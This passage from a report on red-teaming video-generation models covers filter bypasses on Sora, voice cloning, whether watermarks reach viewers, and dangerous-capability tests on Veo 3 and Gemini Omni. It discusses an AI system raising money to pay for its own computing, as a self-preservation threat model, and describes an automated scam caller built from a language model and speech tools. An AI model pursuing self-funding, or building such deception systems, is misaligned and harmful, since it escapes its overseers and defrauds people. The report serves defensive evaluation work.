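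The NewsGuard test also shows that a result can go out of date within days. On 10 October, one request produced videos of a man resembling Ukraine's President Zelensky, despite the block on public figures. Repeated attempts from several accounts on 15 and 16 October failed. Testers should publish the date of each test and repeat the test, since a hosted service can change quickly.

### Voices and edits to real footage

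OpenAI counted voice as part of a person's likeness. A transcript records the words but not whose voice speaks them, so the transcript scans described earlier would miss a harmless sentence spoken in a stolen voice. OpenAI also blocked attempts to imitate living musicians, and conceded that perfect protection for audio was difficult.

Red teams should check whose voice a model generates as well as what is said, because an advertisement that misuses someone's voice can consist entirely of innocent sentences. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an AI company cloned the singer Arijit Singh's voice without permission and used his likeness in advertising that falsely implied he had endorsed or performed at a virtual event. He had to obtain an injunction from the Bombay High Court. To test for this kind of misuse, a red team can play generated speech to people who know the voice and ask who is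 speaking, or use speaker-recognition software for larger samples. The tests should include prompts that never mention a voice, because a model given a famous face may also generate the matching voice.

Changing the speech in genuine footage may be even more deceptive, because the place, date and people are real and will match when a journalist checks them. Gemini Omni Flash can make such changes, but Google DeepMind restricted the ability in May 2026 while it worked out how to offer it responsibly. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, users could still make videos with their own voice through a personal avatar.

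Withholding a feature is a stronger safeguard than filtering requests for it, since no classifier has to judge each request. But it works only if users can't reach the feature another way. Google offered the model through the Gemini app, YouTube and its film-making tool Flow, and planned to add access for developers. A red team would need to try to change a volunteer's speech through each of these routes, including over several edits.

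### Whether marks reach the viewer

When a filter can't determine whether a clip will deceive anyone, developers rely instead on provenance, which is evidence of where a video came from and how it was made or edited. Provenance tools work in different ways and need different tests.

| Tool | Who can use it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | Anyone with software that reads it | Whether it is still there after an ordinary upload and download, and whether the platform shows it |
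| Visible mark | Any viewer | Whether people notice it and know what it means |
| SynthID, Google's invisible watermark | Anyone, through the Gemini app, Gemini in Chrome or Google Search | How often the check finds it after ordinary sharing, and how often it wrongly flags real footage |
| OpenAI's internal image and audio search | OpenAI's staff | How quickly and accurately staff can answer a victim or journalist |

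Most developers now combine several of these methods. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* lists invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata, and The Next Web reports that ByteDance designed its invisible mark to remain detectable after people share or alter a video. OpenAI said its internal search could trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy", but gave no figure. OpenAI also let paying users of the first Sora download videos without the visible mark because artists found that it got in the way of their work, though the metadata stayed in the file.

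People may believe a fake video even when its mark survives. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos that supposedly showed police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters. All three still carried the visible Sora mark, yet they drew millions of views and many users seemed to think they were real. People who comment may differ from those who only watch, so this doesn't measure how often viewers were deceived, but it does show that testers can't assume viewers will understand a logo.

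People who are unsure whether a video is real may ask a chatbot. In January 2026, NewsGuard showed Sora videos to three chatbots. When the videos had Sora's visible watermark, Gemini recognised all of them as AI-generated, ChatGPT missed 7.5% and Grok missed 30%. Without the watermark, the chatbots missed between 78% and 95%, so they were probably relying mostly on it. OpenAI makes both Sora and ChatGPT, but its ability to trace its own videos was of little use to people who asked ChatGPT.

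Red teams should test every step between the generator and the viewer, because the losses at each step multiply. Suppose metadata survives 90% of uploads, the platform labels half of those videos, and a third of viewers notice the label. Only 15% of viewers would then learn that the video is generated, even though the developer could truthfully report that it marks every file. To find the real figures, testers can post marked clips of volunteers to private accounts on each platform, download them again and check every mark. A separate group of viewers can then watch the clips as the platform displays them and say whether they think each event happened and whether they would share the clip.

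### Deception that depends on context

OpenAI has argued that it is "not practical nor advisable" to prevent every kind of content that becomes a problem only in context. The likely number of false blocks supports this view. Almost everyone who requests a protest scene probably has a legitimate use for it, so a filter strict enough to stop the few who will lie about what the video shows would mostly block film-makers.

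Critics reply that this leaves everyone else to deal with too much of the harm. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) quotes Sam Gregory, head of Witness, a non-profit that fights deceptive AI. He said Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure what they are seeing, whether it is comedy or footage of conflict in Iran, and that the consequences would outlast the app. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished part of the article under a headline about a lack of redress for such harms. Better marks might reduce the uncertainty that worries Gregory, but they give victims no redress, because a woman who can prove that a humiliating video came from Sora still has to get it taken down.

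OpenAI let users report any video, and said it removed content and penalised accounts that broke its rules. But people who had registered a character had the best protection, because they could see and delete every video that used it. Someone who had never joined Sora had to find out that a video existed before they could act.

OpenAI's argument is convincing for a protest scene that misleads only once someone adds a false caption, but weaker for most of the NewsGuard videos, in which an anchor states the falsehood in the clip. A filter could assess those videos without seeing a caption, though it would need a way to check the claim. Testers can separate the two kinds by showing viewers the clips without captions and asking what they think happened. The developer should try to block clips that mislead on their own, but has to rely on marks and quick removal for those that mislead only with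 a caption. A red team can test removal by having a volunteer without an account report a video of themselves, timing how long it takes to come down, and checking whether the service accepts the same clip again.

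## Testing for dangerous capabilities as video models improve

The Microsoft team also asked what more advanced video models might become able to do. Developers use dangerous-capability tests to check for the most serious possibilities, where a model could materially help with severe harm, such as weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google have each published a judgement on whether a video model has such capabilities. Both judgements were reassuring, but they rest on different kinds of evidence.

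In December 2024, OpenAI assessed Sora under its Preparedness Framework, which then covered persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI thought Sora could pose a persuasion risk because people might use it for impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (tricking someone into giving up money or access). It had no evidence of significant risk in the other categories. It argued that those risks come from models that interact with computer systems, hold scientific knowledge or make decisions on their own, while Sora only made videos.

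OpenAI described no tests behind this conclusion. The argument was reasonable for Sora, but it holds only while video models do nothing but make videos. Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts*, a guide to Gemini Omni, advertises the model's knowledge of biology, science and mathematics. General-purpose agents also now make videos as one step in a longer task. Anyone applying OpenAI's argument to a 2026 system has to recheck each part of it.

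### What Google tested on Veo 3

Google tested Veo 3 directly in 2025. To assess its capabilities in self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity, Google checked whether the model could produce video tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills, viral content that would raise money, or training data for harmful robots. Google presumably included the fundraising test because an AI system trying to keep itself running would have to pay for computing.

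Google found little evidence of risk in Veo 3. The model rendered text poorly, so a cybersecurity tutorial would be of little use because viewers couldn't read the commands. Small errors made its videos recognisable as fake. It also tended to produce cinematic footage with frequent cuts and dramatic camera angles, whereas a realistic coercive video, such as a faked ransom demand, would look plain and cheaply made. The only ability Google considered notable was turning a photograph into a fairly good deepfake, but dedicated tools did this better and gave more control, especially over speech.

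A second set of tests covered weapons. Google looked at labelled technical cutaways, visual comparisons of explosive and nuclear materials, demonstrations of how radioactive sources are stored, and fake radiological, explosive and missile attacks that might circulate as real. It concluded that Veo 3 was too inaccurate to help anyone meaningfully. The model consistently got the physics and the equipment wrong, even for familiar things like explosions and missile launches.

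Inaccuracy in technical visuals is reassuring, because a wrong diagram is useless to someone building a weapon. It is much less reassuring in fake attack videos, because frightened viewers won't check the shape of the blast. Many people seemed to believe the Sora protest videos despite the visible watermark. Weapons experts should therefore judge the diagrams, but ordinary people should judge the fake attacks, watching on their phones in a closed study where researchers tell them afterwards that the videos were fake.

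The heading for Google's weapons tests includes chemical and biological weapons, but none of the tests listed under it covers either. This is probably the most important gap to fill, because practical laboratory skills are hard to learn from text and a good demonstration might teach them better. A red team can test this without dangerous material by asking the model for videos of ordinary teaching-laboratory techniques, having experts mark the errors, and checking whether beginners who watch the videos perform the techniques better.

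Google also published no sample sizes or scores. If none of 30 videos was useful to an attacker, the true rate could still plausibly be almost 10%. If none of 300 was, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Without sample sizes and scores, outsiders can't tell how much a later model has improved. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping its prompts, running the old and new models side by side, and having the same judges rate the videos without knowing which model made which.

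Even an accurate video is dangerous only if it helps people more than the material they can already find. For cybersecurity, testers could give one group of beginners the video model and another group ordinary search and existing tutorials, then have both attempt the same exercise on a practice network. If the first group does no better, the model has added little for beginners.

### When to test again

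Developers are trying to fix each weakness that reassured Google, so Google's reasons are useful as a list of conditions for retesting. The table compares them with what Google has published about Gemini Omni. It also includes clip length, which wasn't one of Google's reasons but has since increased. The Omni claims come mostly from Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card, its prompt guide, and Oberoi's account of the November release, version 1.2.

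| Weakness in Veo 3 | What Google has published about Gemini Omni | When to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Poor text | Demonstrations include a caption for each letter of the alphabet, but perfectly accurate text "remains a challenge" | Viewers can read and follow a harmless set of written steps without errors |
| Visible errors | Version 1.2 has less drifting and morphing; the May card lists complex motion as a weakness | Viewers struggle to tell generated clips from real ones |
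| Cinematic style | Users can request one continuous shot, choose the camera angle and fix the first and last frames | The model reliably produces plain, unbroken footage on request |
| Weak control of speech | Version 1.2 has more natural dialogue and lip movement; Google restricted changes to speech in existing footage | The model speaks a supplied script word for word, or Google lifts the restriction |
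| Inaccurate physics | The model can "simulate real-world physics", as in a demonstration of a marble on a track | Experts find few errors in harmless technical processes |
| Short clips (not one of Google's reasons) | Version 1.2 makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds, compared with a limit of 10 seconds in version 1.1 | The limit rises, or users can join clips without a visible break |

Developers choose demonstrations that work, so these don't prove that Omni meets the conditions. According to Agentpedia, a guide for software developers, a reviewer at The Verge who tried the May version said its results were "deep in the uncanny valley". A video of a marble rolling down a track also shows very little about whether a model understands explosives. But Google reports progress on most of these weaknesses, so the Veo 3 result is too old to replace a test of Omni.

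Testers should pay particular attention to videos made by joining clips. Agentpedia reports that Omni 1.1 uses up to 10 seconds of earlier footage when it extends a scene, while Veo used only the final second. Using more footage should make it easier to keep the same room, face and voice through a video of several minutes, which is closer than a single clip to the length of a tutorial or a staged confession. Testers should therefore judge the longest video a user can assemble, not just the longest clip the model can generate at once.

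The May card gives no results for dangerous capabilities. Its planned evaluations, of tasks such as text-to-video and editing, measure quality. The card links to a frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Results for that model may indicate what knowledge Omni contains, but they can't show whether video makes that knowledge easier to use.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index shows that Google has since updated the Omni Flash card, on 27 August 2026, and added a card for version 1.2, dated 5 November. Agentpedia reports that the August version also covers Omni 1.1, still lists text, complex motion and consistency across edits as weaknesses, and describes abilities without giving scores. A team preparing to test version 1.2 should start with the November card and, if that card has no comparable results, ask Google for the Veo 3 prompts.

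Repeating the tests is affordable. According to Agentpedia, Omni Flash cost developers roughly $0.10 per second of video in June, so generating ten 10-second videos for each of 100 prompts would have cost about $1,000. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced a further 30% price cut. Paying experts to watch a thousand videos would cost far more than generating them.

Testers also have to record which version and access route they used. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists audio as unsupported, although the May card lists it as an input.

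### Abilities that nobody trained for

A red team that tests only for known weaknesses can miss unexpected abilities. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, without additional training, and checked whether the resulting video solved the task. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged qualitatively and 7 that they scored. The tasks included finding the edges of objects, editing images and solving mazes.

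Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. One success in ten is enough for an attacker. But the size of the jump matters more for safety testing, because it shows that a single release can make a dangerous-capability result out of date.

A later paper, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo and colleagues, 2025), concluded more cautiously that Veo 3 and similar models were not yet reliable reasoners on their own. The models did fairly well on short, local visual problems but poorly on long chains of cause and effect and on abstract logic. The two papers are compatible, since a model can have many new abilities and still use them unreliably. Both tested models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

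The results of both papers undermine the assumption that a video model can do only what its developer trained it to do. OpenAI's judgement of Sora relied on a similar assumption. But neither paper shows that video models have become dangerous. Solving a maze in a picture doesn't help anyone attack a computer network, and a model can draw a correct path without being able to pursue a goal outside the video.

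These abilities seem most likely to matter in robotics, because a video of a hand or machine completing a task is also a kind of plan. Google expects generated video to help train useful robots. If it does, it would probably help train harmful ones too, which explains the robot test on Veo 3. Testers can measure this safely by training a robot arm on generated videos of a harmless task, such as stacking boxes, and comparing it with an arm trained on the same amount of real footage.

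### When video is one part of a larger system

A model that is harmless alone can become dangerous when someone connects it to other tools. In one case study, Bullwinkel and colleagues built an automated telephone-style scammer from a language model and two ordinary speech tools. One tool transcribed the target's speech for the model, and the other read the model's replies aloud in a natural voice with an adjustable tone. The team also gave the model information about persuasion tactics. The components were readily available, and a test of either speech tool alone would have found nothing wrong.

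The exercise showed that such a system can be built, but not how many people would fall for the scam, because the team reported no success rate. Testers could measure how much a moving face adds by recruiting volunteers who agree to take part in a study of deception, then asking each for a worthless code by voice alone, by voice with a photograph, or by live video. If 20% of people complied with the voice alone, the study would need roughly 290 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

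Live video would also weaken existing safeguards. OpenAI said that Sora took a few seconds to make a video, and that it used this time to run slower, more precise checks. A live call leaves almost no time for such checks, and there is no finished clip to inspect before the victim sees it. The call also may not produce a file that could carry C2PA metadata. Red teams should therefore measure how many seconds of prohibited video reach the viewer before a filter cuts the call, and test whether an invisible watermark survives the compression used by calling software.

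Interactive world models pose a different problem because their content depends on what the user does as well as on the prompt. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a scene that a user can move through in real time. A fixed list of prompts covers very little of what such a model can generate. If a user can choose among just four actions each second, there are more than a million possible sequences in the first ten seconds. Testers would need automated players that explore many paths, as well as human testers who pursue a particular harmful goal.

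Some forecasts go further and include an attacker rehearsing in a generated copy of a real building. This would only help if the model reproduced the layout accurately, since a convincing corridor in the wrong place would mislead the attacker. Red teamers could easily design a harmless test in which volunteers explore a generated copy of an office and then try to find a room in the real one, while a comparison group uses a floor plan. Until such a test shows a benefit, rehearsal remains a forecast.

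Agents already use video tools. GPT-6 Astra, for example, researched, scripted and edited a YouTube video. Such agents weaken Google's reassurance about Veo 3, because nearly every reason for it was a weakness in one component that an agent can work around. An agent can add accurate text with ordinary editing software, take the voice from a specialised speech tool, and cut out the frames with errors. It can also try again. If only 10% of clips are free of visible errors, 30 attempts have about a 96% chance of producing at least one good clip, and would cost around $30 for 10-second clips at the June price.

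The test of viral fundraising content most clearly needs repeating with an agent. Veo 3 could make a clip but couldn't open an account, publish the clip, read the comments or collect donations. A red team could give an agent the tools to do these things on a simulated social network with play money, then record how much it raises and how often a person has to step in. Agents have been shown to make a complete video from one instruction. Earning enough to pay for their own computing without human help would be a much larger step, and the YouTube experiment is not evidence that they can do it.

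### Whether attackers need a better video model

A sceptic can argue that most attackers don't need these capabilities. Google compared Veo 3 with dedicated deepfake tools and found that the dedicated tools were better. An attacker can put a false caption on old footage of a real explosion, which requires no generator and has no physics errors. People who want to learn about computer security can already watch tutorials with readable text, made by people who know the subject.

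This argument is persuasive for technical instruction, where a video model has to improve on material that is accurate and free. It also holds for a well-funded attacker with a single target, who can buy a specialist tool and take the time to learn it. In these cases, red teams should expect small effects and shouldn't treat an impressive clip as evidence of severe risk.

This argument is less persuasive for large-scale fraud and impersonation. A specialist tool may produce the better fake, but a general model that accepts plain instructions lets many more people make an adequate one, and an agent can make a different version for each target. Old footage can't show a particular employee's manager asking for a payment. The comparison with dedicated tools also dates from 2025, and Google has since reported better speech, the weakness it singled out in Veo 3's deepfakes. Testers can settle much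 of the disagreement by asking inexperienced people to complete the same harmless task, impersonating a consenting volunteer, and assigning them either a dedicated tool or the newest video model. They can then measure how many people finish, how long they take, and how many viewers believe the result.
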